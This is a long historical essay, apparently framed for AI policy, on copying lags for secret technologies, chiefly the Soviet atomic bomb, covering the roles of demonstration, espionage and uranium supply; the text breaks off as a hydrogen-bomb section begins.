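# How long secret strategic technologies took to copy once rivals knew they worked, and what this says about AI secrets

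## What a copying lag is, and the recorded dates

A copying lag is the time between the first working version of a technology and a rival's first working version. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union exploded its own in August 1949, so the Soviet copying lag was four years and one month. Some lags for jet engines, radar, missiles, ciphers and industrial processes were much shorter, and some were much longer.

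If a rival learns only that a secret technology works, how much sooner will it build its own? American scientists argued over a version of this question in 1945, before their government had revealed the atomic bomb. The question has returned with artificial intelligence, because AI companies keep some of their best methods unpublished and want to know how long they can keep them secret.

Much of the writing on AI policy uses the atomic bomb as a precedent. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that they disagree about secrecy, among other themes. Hatz also covers critics of the comparison, who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect.

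### Kinds of knowledge

*Existence knowledge* means knowing that something works without knowing how. Newspaper readers had this knowledge about the atomic bomb the day after Hiroshima. A *demonstration* is the test, use in war or product release that provides existence knowledge. *Explicit knowledge* is whatever people can write down and hand over, such as the weight of uranium-235 a bomb needs. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people learn by doing and that documents convey poorly or not at all. For example, a machinist who can hear that a cut is going wrong would struggle to explain that skill in a manual.

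*Absorptive capacity* is a rival's ability to use what it learns, given its scientists, industry and money. Drawings of a graphite reactor are of little use to a country that cannot make very pure graphite. The American wartime bomb programme used about 2,000 tonnes of it, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

An *algorithmic secret* is an unpublished method that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. For example, a company has one if it finds a way of ordering its training data that halves its computing bill and tells nobody. Guarding the method is different from guarding the trained model, because a thief could copy the model's file without learning the method, and an engineer who remembers the method could take it to a new employer without copying any files.

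### The four parts of a lag

The lag covers four steps. A government or firm decides to commit serious money, its scientists find a design that works, its industry builds the means of production, and its workers make the first unit. These steps overlap (the Americans were building their plants while the bomb designers were still at work), but a different kind of knowledge shortens each one.

Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, to a usable American bomb. The US government took no serious part for about the first half year, gave minor support for the next three years, and gave major support for the last three, when it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. More than half of the whole period therefore passed before the United States committed itself, and knowing that a bomb works can shorten this part.

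Explicit knowledge helps most with the design, but it shortens the lag only if rivals notice it and understand its use. The wartime programmes got stuck at this stage on points that could have been explained in a few sentences. American scientists did not consider the right kind of uranium bomb, one that uses fast neutrons, for two years, until the British told them about it. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a material for reactors. The British learned of their mistake from the Americans, but the Germans never found theirs. Soviet physicists had published a correct result for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans appear not to have noticed.

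About two thirds of American spending on the bomb went on construction. Oak Ridge, which mainly separated uranium, took 60% of the total, the plutonium plant at Hanford took 20%, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. Ord warns that these figures don't directly measure difficulty, because first-rate scientists were cheap to employ but almost impossible to find in larger numbers before the war ended. Plant drawings help a rival, but it also needs materials, money and people who have run similar machinery, so tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity matter more for copying a plant than for copying a paper design.

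Tacit knowledge matters again when workers make the first article, because they are handling materials and tolerances that are new to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) repeats a common view that tacit knowledge, complexity and weak institutions helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The line between tacit and explicit knowledge is not sharp, though. During the Second World War, American, British and Soviet teams failed to make gas centrifuges work for separating uranium. Small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union later succeeded with fairly minor changes, such as spinning the rotor on a needle with a loose bearing. It took hands-on work to find that design, but it can now be explained in one sentence.

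### A single bit of information

Ord makes the best-known case for the power of existence knowledge. He writes that the feasibility of atomic weapons was only "a single bit of information", the answer to one yes-or-no question, but among the most important secrets. His reasoning starts from how little governments knew about what a bomb would require. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 would need to weigh 44 tons to sustain an explosion. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the figure at "a pound or two". In 1941 the British government's expert committee estimated that a plant for uranium bombs would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times that. Nobody could say with confidence whether a programme would take years or decades.

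A government in this position may spend heavily and get nothing. Ord compares the choice to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the winner gets the prize. A bidder who suspects there may be no prize bids low or doesn't bid. A rival that sees the technology demonstrated learns that the prize exists and that a large enough effort will succeed.

Ord's evidence is that the Soviet Union enlarged its bomb project in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima. The 1942 expansion is weaker evidence, because no bomb existed yet and Moscow had learned from spies only that the Americans, British and Germans were working on one. That expansion was also small, and by 1943 the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The much larger expansion in August 1945, once the bomb was known to work, fits Ord's argument well.

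But Stalin also learned from Hiroshima that the United States had the bomb and would use it. A government in his place might have ordered a crash programme out of fear even if its physicists had been certain of success for years, so the timing alone cannot show whether he acted from fear or because he now knew a bomb could work. Good theory can also partly substitute for knowing that a weapon works. The United States made its own major commitment in 1942 without any demonstration, largely on the basis of British calculations.

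*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum written before Hiroshima by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, argued against a surprise attack on Japan, mostly on grounds of trust and international control. For readers who had no faith in international control, it also argued that if a race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start. The scientists expected that without a demonstration of the bomb, other nations would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". Once the first bomb had gone off, they expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level if American work continued.

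The same memorandum said that Russian scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever anyone concealed. It therefore treated the hidden bit as a way to delay the start of a race, not to prevent one. Other Manhattan Project veterans went further after the war. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* reports that the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists held that there was "no secret to be kept", since Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the physics.

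"A single bit" also understates what rivals learned in August 1945, because they learned that an aircraft could carry the bomb and that the Americans had more than one. On 12 August, six days after Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. The government withheld implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium from all sides. The world therefore had an official outline of the method less than a week after learning that the bomb worked, and no later programme offers a clean test of how much that knowledge alone helped.

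### A worked illustration

An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how knowing that a technology works can save a rival time and where it cannot.

A government wants a device that may not be possible. Its scientists see five candidate routes. If the device is possible, exactly one route leads to it, and they can't tell in advance which one. They put the chance that the device is possible at one half. A fully funded team tests one route a year. The device is possible, but the scientists don't know that.

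If someone names the right route, the search takes one year. If the government knows only that the device exists, it is equally likely to try the working route first, second, third, fourth or fifth, so the search takes an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 years.

A government that did not know whether the device was possible would also take three years on average to find it, if it paid for the same search. Knowing that the device is possible does not show where to look. Doubt causes delay by making the government less willing to fund the search. A full search costs an average of three annual budgets if the device is possible and five if it is not, or four at even odds. Since the search succeeds only half the time, the doubting government should pay for it only if the device is worth more than eight annual budgets. A government that knows the device is possible should pay if it is worth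 more than three. If the device is worth six, the doubting government turns the programme down and leaves the question to a small university group, which costs almost nothing but needs two years per route. The group's search takes six years on average.

| What the rival knows | Average search | Longest search | Average total, with 4 years to build the plant and the first article |
|---|---|---|---|
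| Nothing | 6 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| That the device works | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Which route works | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |

In this example, knowing that the device works saves three years, and knowing which route works saves two more. That split depends entirely on the assumptions; a rival that had already funded the full search would save nothing by learning that the device works. The last column also shows that information shortens the total by less when a technology needs heavy industry. Knowing the right route cuts the search to a sixth of its length but only halves the total, because the plant still has to be built. For a technology that needs hardly any new plant, the total would stay close to the search time.

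The two governments also draw different conclusions from failure. After four routes have failed, the government that was unsure the device was possible has lowered its estimate of the chance from one half to one in six, and its finance ministry would probably close the project just before it tried the route that works. The government that knows the device works concludes from the same four failures that the fifth route must be the right one.

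The difference grows when tests can go wrong, as they did with graphite. Suppose each test of the working route has a one-in-five chance of failing by mistake. If all five routes fail, a government that knows the technology works will realize it has made an error and start again, while a government that doubts it works has no reason to. Starting again raises the first government's average search from 3 years to 4.25. Ord notes that once the wrong graphite measurement had been recorded, it was hard for anyone to see the need to measure again.

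Rivals can also learn that a component of a technology works. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, so they could not build one yet. In 1943 they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. Almost immediately they found the arrangement that makes this possible, in which lumps of uranium are spaced through the material that slows the neutrons.

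A rich rival can try every route at the same time. With five teams, the government in the example finishes in one year whether or not anyone tells it which route works, so a tip saves it money instead of time. The United States did roughly this in the Second World War, when it tried every method of separating uranium it could think of and developed uranium and plutonium bombs side by side.

### The recorded dates

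Ord gives the years in which the first five nuclear powers acquired three technologies, adapting a table from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fission bomb is the type dropped on Hiroshima. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger one. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile. The figures in brackets are the number of years after the American date.

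| | United States | Soviet Union | United Kingdom | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 (1 or 3) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968, bought (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

Summaries of this record tend to cite the shortest gaps. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reader's guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's finding as a gap of "a few months to a few years" between leading projects and those following them. That range fits the Soviet column, but every other gap in the table is at least five years, and the longest is 26. The nearest follower's gap is therefore a guide to how soon the first rival will catch up, while most rivals can be expected to take far longer.

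The British fission date is the hardest to reconcile with the view that scientific secrets determined how long copying took. British scientists worked inside the Manhattan Project, and in June 1945 Franck and colleagues judged that the British knew as much as the Americans about the basic science and lacked only some of the engineering processes. Yet Britain tested its bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. Ignorance of the physics is very unlikely to have been the main cause of the delay.

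The table's nine-year lag for the British missile reflects when an ally chose to sell, not how long copying takes, because Britain bought Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, from the United States. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, thinks new technologies ordinarily spread through sale, because the owner usually gains more by selling or leasing a technology than by keeping it. He acknowledges that war changes this calculation, since a sale may then arm an enemy.

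### Which clock, and which thing

Each lag in the table depends on the chosen start and finish. For the Soviet fission bomb, counting from the first American test gives nearly the same lag as counting from the demonstration at Hiroshima, which came three weeks later. But a firm or an intelligence agency may use a secret method for years before any outsider suspects it. A lag counted from the first working version then includes years when rivals had nothing to react to.

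The lag changes more when it is measured from the rival's own decision to pursue the technology. The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme in 1939, downgraded it after the German invasion in 1941, raised it to a moderate effort in 1943 and expanded it greatly in August 1945. Its bomb therefore took ten, six or four years, depending on whether its commitment is dated to 1939, 1943 or 1945. The United States took a little under three years from the start of major support in September 1942 to its first test. So the Soviet Union took longer after its full commitment than the United States had, although it knew that a bomb worked and had stolen a good deal of explicit knowledge. Neither kind of knowledge removed the need to build plants to make the fissile material.

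The lag also depends on whether it is measured to a first successful test or to a usable force. Shortly after the war, the United States estimated that it could make about six uranium bombs and ten to twelve plutonium bombs a year, and a country with a single tested device was a long way from matching that. The Franck memorandum gave two forecasts because of this difference, and the Soviet test of 1949 supports only the shorter one. In the missile row, the lag runs to deployment, which puts the United States first by a year. Measuring to first flight would put the Soviet Union first, since its R-7 missile flew in August 1957 and a version of it put Sputnik into orbit that October.

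The length of a lag also depends on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet test of 1953 used fusion but drew most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. Nobody disputes these dates, but the lag behind the American test of November 1952 is nine months if the 1953 test counts and three years if it doesn't.

The long lags on the right of the table are the hardest to interpret, because a country that does not want a weapon has no reason to hurry. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted some 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with deliverable weapons. Fourteen explored the idea and went no further, although everyone knew that the bomb worked. France's fifteen years and China's nineteen include any time their leaders spent on other priorities, undecided,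 or hoping to do without the bomb. They are upper limits on how long the technical work required, and the true figures may be much lower. Of the four rivals in the table, the Soviet Union came closest to working at full speed from the day of the demonstration.

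## The Soviet atomic bomb: what the demonstration, the spies and the uranium each contributed

Historians can follow the Soviet bomb project closely because its veterans began to talk in the late 1980s and Russia later declassified many of the project's papers. David Holloway wrote the first comprehensive history, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and revisited the story using newer documents in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). With these records, historians can compare what Moscow learned from abroad with how the government responded.

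### What Moscow learned during the war

The Soviet Union had physicists who could use a stolen report. Most of the project's key scientists came from Leningrad, many from Abram Ioffe's physics institute there. Opinions differ on how good Soviet nuclear physics was before the war. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes outstanding research and Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Rudolf Peierls, one of the two physicists behind the British "pound or two" estimate, judged the field not very strong when he reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995.

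Theorists could get far without machines, however. Shortly before the German invasion of June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb, which made one look practical. They did this without help from spies, building on a paper that Peierls had published openly, which he and Frisch also used in Britain. The invasion stopped the work before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish.

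The first hint of an American project was that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. Georgii Flerov, a young nuclear physicist, noticed this, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 urging a Soviet one. Ord dates Flerov's discovery to 1940, when prominent names began to disappear from the journals. Flerov had correctly inferred that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but he could not tell from the missing papers whether they would succeed. Peierls doubted that the letter alone made a difference.

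By then Soviet intelligence had held much better evidence for half a year. The MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that building one would take about two to three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent working as a British minister's private secretary, passed on the findings, which reached Moscow by October. Nobody acted on them. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information.

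News of German work on a bomb later reached Stalin by another route. On 28 September 1942 he signed an order, drafted by Ioffe, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. That autumn Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of the work, read the stolen MAUD report, which had gone unused for about a year. He told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

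The intelligence of 1943 changed the project's direction. It showed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would turn some of that uranium into plutonium, a new element that can fuel a bomb. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, which is far easier than separating two forms of uranium from each other. American, German and British physicists had each worked this out from theory in 1940 or early 1941, according to Ord, but the Soviets learned it from spies. A 1940 paper in the *Physical Review* on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, had contained a strong clue, but Soviet physicists used it only after the spies had told them what to look for.

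Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied the most important information about the weapon itself. He reported that plutonium atoms split on their own often enough to ruin a bomb that fires one piece of metal at another, because the chain reaction starts too early. Soviet scientists could not have measured this because they had no plutonium. Fuchs also described the solution, implosion, in June 1945 and again in more detail that autumn. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, added details of the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inwards. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages.

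The project nevertheless stayed small. Holloway calculates that it had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people, including support staff, at Kurchatov's laboratory. Although they knew about the plutonium route and had heard of implosion, they were still planning laboratory work.

### What Hiroshima changed

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. It set up a nine-member committee to direct the work and an agency to manage the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 at its peak.

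Stalin already knew a good deal about the American bomb. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device around 10 July, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. At the Potsdam conference later that month, President Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual destructive power. Three Soviet officials present recalled in their memoirs that Stalin then spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. Even so, Holloway believes that Hiroshima shocked Stalin. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as the agents had predicted for the test, and Holloway has seen no documents showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use it on Japan.

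Reed and Kramish report in *Trinity at Dubna* that speakers at a 1996 reunion of the Soviet project's veterans thought Stalin had not grasped the bomb's political meaning until Hiroshima. Similarly, in Holloway's account, Stalin did not expect war soon, but he expected Washington to use its monopoly to dictate the terms of the peace. On this reading, fear of American pressure did more to produce the crash programme than the discovery that a bomb was possible.

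Knowing that the bomb worked probably also removed a reason to distrust the scientists and the spies. Kurchatov had needed little persuading since 1942, but Beria had suspected a British trick, and he went on doubting his own physicists. When they started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. Someone this suspicious could dismiss a stolen report or a calculation, but not the destruction of a city. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also made the stolen papers more valuable, because Kurchatov now knew that the Americans had built a working bomb, and he had what looked like a description of it.

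### The Smyth Report and the deleted sentence

Smyth said he wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, for engineers and scientists who could inform their fellow citizens. By the end of 1945, Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies in translation, and scientists on the Soviet project used it as a textbook.

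Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped. Ord thinks it was of relatively little use to the Soviets beyond confirming what the spies had reported. Michael Gordin rates it higher in his book *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of engineers and workers. Both can be right, because the report reached people the stolen material did not. Managers could give the report to anyone, while Kurchatov had to keep much of the stolen material to himself and could not tell his colleagues where the rest came from. Some of them credited him with remarkable intuition.

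The first edition of the Smyth Report, about 1,000 copies issued in August 1945, mentioned that unexpected *poisoning* had very nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford from operating. Poisoning occurs when fission products, above all xenon, absorb neutrons, which can shut a reactor down. Someone on the American side removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, noticed this in 1948 and concluded that a Soviet reader had gone through the text in great detail.

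Ord goes further and writes that the discrepancy alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. The Russian text is good evidence that somebody compared the editions, but it can't show what the reactor designers learned. They may have learned nothing, since Reed and Kramish report that intelligence sources had warned Kurchatov about poisoning. When the first Soviet production reactor started in 1948, it had enough margin to overcome the poisoning.

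### How much time the spies saved

The *espionage saving* is the time between the actual test, on 29 August 1949, and the *counterfactual date*, when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spies. Nobody can observe that date, and people have estimated it in very different ways.

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in a magazine interview in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it. The newspaper gives no calculation for Dean's estimate.

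In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union 18 months or more, and it gave more of its reasoning. Its staff asked how much further ahead the American project would have been if the Americans had known early in the war what the Russians learned by the end of 1945. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, and only one process proved worth keeping, so a rival who knew which one could skip the other two.

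This is a sensible starting point, but the comparison is rough. The Americans built the plants at the same time, so the tip would probably have saved them more money than time. The committee also counted four men, Fuchs, Greenglass, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, though it had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. It did not include Cairncross.

The historian Richard Rhodes, whose argument Ord summarises, estimated that spying saved the Soviets about two years. His main reason was that they learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945, 29 months later. But for most of those months the project had few people and almost no uranium, so the early knowledge may have saved less time than that. Soviet physicists might also have thought of plutonium themselves, as physicists in three other countries did.

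Holloway concluded in his 1994 book that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He pointed to the country's strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers and its nuclear research from 1939 to 1941. Holloway is a leading historian of the programme, but he did not derive this estimate from a model or a schedule, and a range of two calendar years is imprecise.

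In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin doubted that the spies saved the Soviets any time, because the Soviets laboriously checked and adapted what they received. Khariton, who led the bomb's design, could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so he and his colleagues tested everything themselves. Gordin did grant that the stolen data spared them much uncertainty.

| Estimate | Whose help it covers | Espionage saving | Counterfactual date |
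|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 1950 | Fuchs | 1 to 2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Joint Committee, 1951 | Fuchs and three others | At least 18 months | February 1951 or later |
| Holloway, 1994 | All intelligence about the American bomb | 16 to 40 months | 1951 or 1952 |
| Rhodes, 1995 | All spies, mainly on plutonium | About 2 years | About August 1951 |
| Gordin, 2009 | All spies | Possibly none | Possibly 1949 |

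The participants' accounts don't settle how much espionage contributed. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the first bomb. Khariton had his own work to defend, but Vladimir Barkovsky, a retired spy who might have been expected to claim more for intelligence, largely agreed. He told the Dubna reunion that intelligence had saved time but had not played the most important role. He said it was useful only to scientists who could interpret it, and that practical know-how was much harder to pass on. Most of the scientists couldn't judge, because they had never known which of their instructions came from stolen papers.

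Gordin's argument is weakest on implosion. Checking a finished design takes work, but a team without one must first discover that it needs implosion. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would have had to discover that plutonium splits on its own too often for the simpler kind of bomb. Their experimental reactor could have given them traces of plutonium to measure from 1947, but they had no metallic plutonium until early 1949. They might have guessed the problem sooner, since Flerov had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium splits on its own. Still, it is hard to believe that Fuchs's information saved them no time.

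### The second bomb as a test

The Soviet Union tested both a copied bomb and one of its own design, so comparing them seems to offer a direct check on what copying contributed. The copy, RDS-1, was tested in August 1949. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, Khariton wrote its specification in 1946 for a weapon built like Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to be quick.

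Soviet physicists tested RDS-2, the first bomb of Soviet design, on 24 September 1951, almost 25 months after they tested RDS-1, the copy. RDS-2 had half the diameter of RDS-1 and two-thirds of its weight, and it gave twice the yield from less material. If RDS-2 is a guide to when they would have had a bomb without Fuchs's design, that design saved them about two years, which agrees with Rhodes and with the early end of Holloway's range.

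The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two years between RDS-1 and RDS-2 could overstate or understate the time saved. Reed and Kramish write that the designers began work on their own weapon only once they had RDS-1. Had they started in 1946, they might have finished well before 1951, which would make the saving smaller. They might also have settled for a cruder design, since a first bomb does not need to be small or efficient. But they came to RDS-2 with years of practice on an implosion bomb that worked. A team without the American design would have had to build up that experience alone, so the saving could also be longer than two years. Nobody has measured either error.

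The uranium route gives another rough check. A bomb made from highly enriched uranium does not need implosion, so the Soviets could have built one without Fuchs's design. But they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so this too suggests a date of 1951 or later if they had failed to work out implosion. Even this date may be too early for a Soviet Union without spies, because Fuchs had also passed on the theory of the main American separation process.

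### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

In 1945 the Soviet Union had few known uranium deposits and only about five tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needs about 50. Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, had set out to buy up the world's supply, and by the end of the war the Americans and British controlled at least 90% of the known high-grade ore. American troops also removed about 1,000 tonnes of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to pass to Soviet control.

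They missed some uranium, which Khariton and the physicist Isaak Kikoin found in 1945, hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Holloway puts the store at 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, while Reed and Kramish put it at 45 tonnes of uranium. These figures don't match even after allowing for the oxygen. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If so, it saved as much time as the low end of Dean's estimate for Fuchs.

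That year applies to the experimental reactor, though. The bomb may have gained less, because the reactor that made its plutonium held 150 tonnes of uranium, more than the German store could supply. Most of the early uranium came from mines in Eastern Europe, especially large deposits in eastern Germany that the Soviets identified in 1946. More than 250 survey teams also searched for uranium in the Soviet Union. Few deposits were known, mainly because hardly anyone had needed uranium before the war. Groves's monopoly slowed the Soviet project considerably, but it could not last once a determined government started looking for new deposits.

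Skilled Germans helped turn the ore into metal. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project, went to the Soviet Union in 1945 with six colleagues. American bombers had already destroyed his plant near Berlin to keep it out of Soviet hands. By 1947 his group was producing metal on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, according to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history written for the CIA. After the first test Riehl received the highest Soviet honour, Hero of Socialist Labour. His group brought experience of making uranium metal, which the Soviets could not have got from drawings.

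The Soviet experimental reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from Enrico Fermi's first reactor in Chicago to the test in New Mexico. The Soviet team was no faster, despite what it knew in advance. But it was working in a country that the war had wrecked, so the information may have made up for the poverty. Comparing the two intervals cannot show how much the information helped or how much the poverty hurt.

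The spies' documents did not cover everything the chemical plant needed. Barkovsky said that it had been virtually impossible to steal the details of fuel reprocessing and metallurgy. The Radium Institute in Leningrad had devised a way to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and expected it to purify the metal by a factor of a million. In practice the factor was 860, and the chemists had to redevelop the process from the beginning. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who joined the plant in 1948, said at Dubna that only 40% of the plutonium metal made it through fabrication. Much of the rest went out with the waste or settled on the ceiling as dust, which she swept from the rafters without a mask or gloves.

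The plant had made enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June 1949, and deliveries went on until August. Assembly tests began on 18 August and the bomb exploded 11 days later. Because plutonium was among the last things to arrive, the stolen design brought the test forward only if Soviet physicists would otherwise have finished their own design after the summer of 1949. They probably would have, given how late they would have had plutonium to study. But the stolen design would have saved less than the full time they needed to design a bomb, because they could have done much of that work while the plant was being built.

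Kurchatov had seen more of the stolen material than any other Soviet scientist, yet he underestimated the remaining work by about two years. He had originally promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to say that they could not meet the date.

### What the Americans expected

American officials mostly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Gordin collects forecasts from the time in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves estimated up to ten years in September 1945, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five years, until 1951. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable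 one.

Groves had asked the companies that built his plants, and Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, found their answers in the records of 1945. An official of DuPont, the chemical company that had built Hanford, remembered building an ammonia plant in Moscow where the workers let the machinery "pound itself to death". The president of Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, said that the plant depended on special steels, ceramics and vacuum tubes, and doubted that Soviet industry could make equipment precise enough. Others expected the Soviets to run short of technicians and spare parts. In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets would need at least ten years even if the United States had sent them its complete blueprints in 1945. He wrote that the blueprints for Oak Ridge alone would have weighed more than 230 tons.

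The industrialists' forecasts were fairly accurate when limited to plants like their own. DuPont's president said that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build something like Hanford, assuming they had the basic plans. They had enough plutonium for one bomb three years and ten months after Stalin's decree. The vice-president of Union Carbide, which ran the main uranium separation plant, expected the Soviets to need at least ten years to build a similar plant without American knowledge. They had Fuchs's account of the process, and they made their first highly enriched uranium about six years after the war. Groves wrongly stretched such estimates into forecasts of up to twenty years for a first bomb.

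Houghton blames the mistaken forecasts on mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. Gordin gives Groves more credit, because uranium, heavy industry and the needs of civilians did slow the Soviets most, as Groves expected. But Groves judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal times and did not account for Stalin's power to force a starving country to build reactors. He also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

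Gordin points out that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves overestimated how long a second country would need because he knew about the uranium monopoly, which most of the physicists did not, and had watched the Americans struggle with every plant. The forecasts were also vague, since few people said whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a test or a stockpile, and many kept saying "five years" as the years passed. The closest forecast came from the Chicago scientists who wrote in June 1945 that rivals would need three or four years to make up the American head start.

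American intelligence learned in 1947 that the Soviets had ordered enough very pure calcium from a German factory to make 60 tonnes of uranium metal a month, and concluded that they were trying to build a large plutonium reactor. The test still came as a surprise. Lowenhaupt writes that plutonium production was much further along than his colleagues had suspected.

### What one case can show

From 1943 to the summer of 1945 the Soviet government kept its bomb project small. It had a growing collection of stolen documents, but no one had yet shown that a bomb would work. Within two weeks of Hiroshima it made the bomb its top priority. This is good evidence that the stolen documents alone were not enough for the government to commit fully. The war explains part of the delay, but the modest request of May 1945 came after Germany's surrender.

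The Soviet case is much weaker evidence of how far knowing that a technology works helps a rival without documents, because the Soviet Union had spies before the demonstration and the Smyth Report within days of it. No record shows how much Stalin was moved by fear and how much by knowing that the bomb worked, and none of the historians' estimates separates the two. Dean, Rhodes and Holloway all asked what would have happened without spies. Isolating the effect of knowing that the bomb worked would require asking what would have happened if the Americans had built it and kept it hidden.

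In their plans of May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another year of laboratory work, so without Hiroshima a crash programme would probably not have begun before the middle of 1946. On that rough estimate, the demonstration brought the commitment forward by at least nine months, through the combined effect of fear and the knowledge that a bomb worked. The difference may have been much larger, since nothing in the plans suggests that a crash programme was due to follow the laboratory work. The serious search for uranium also began only after August 1945, so a later commitment would have delayed the ore as well.

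## The hydrogen bomb: copying when the stolen design did not work

Klaus Fuchs also gave Moscow American plans for a hydrogen bomb, but American physicists found in 1950 that the design could not work. Soviet physicists kept trying to make it work until early 1954, and eventually needed a different idea. Britain, China and France later had to find a working design too, but unlike the Americans, they knew that one existed.

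### Three designs

In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. The basic fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Tritium, a still heavier form, burns more easily but is scarce and expensive. The hard part is getting a large amount of fuel to burn.

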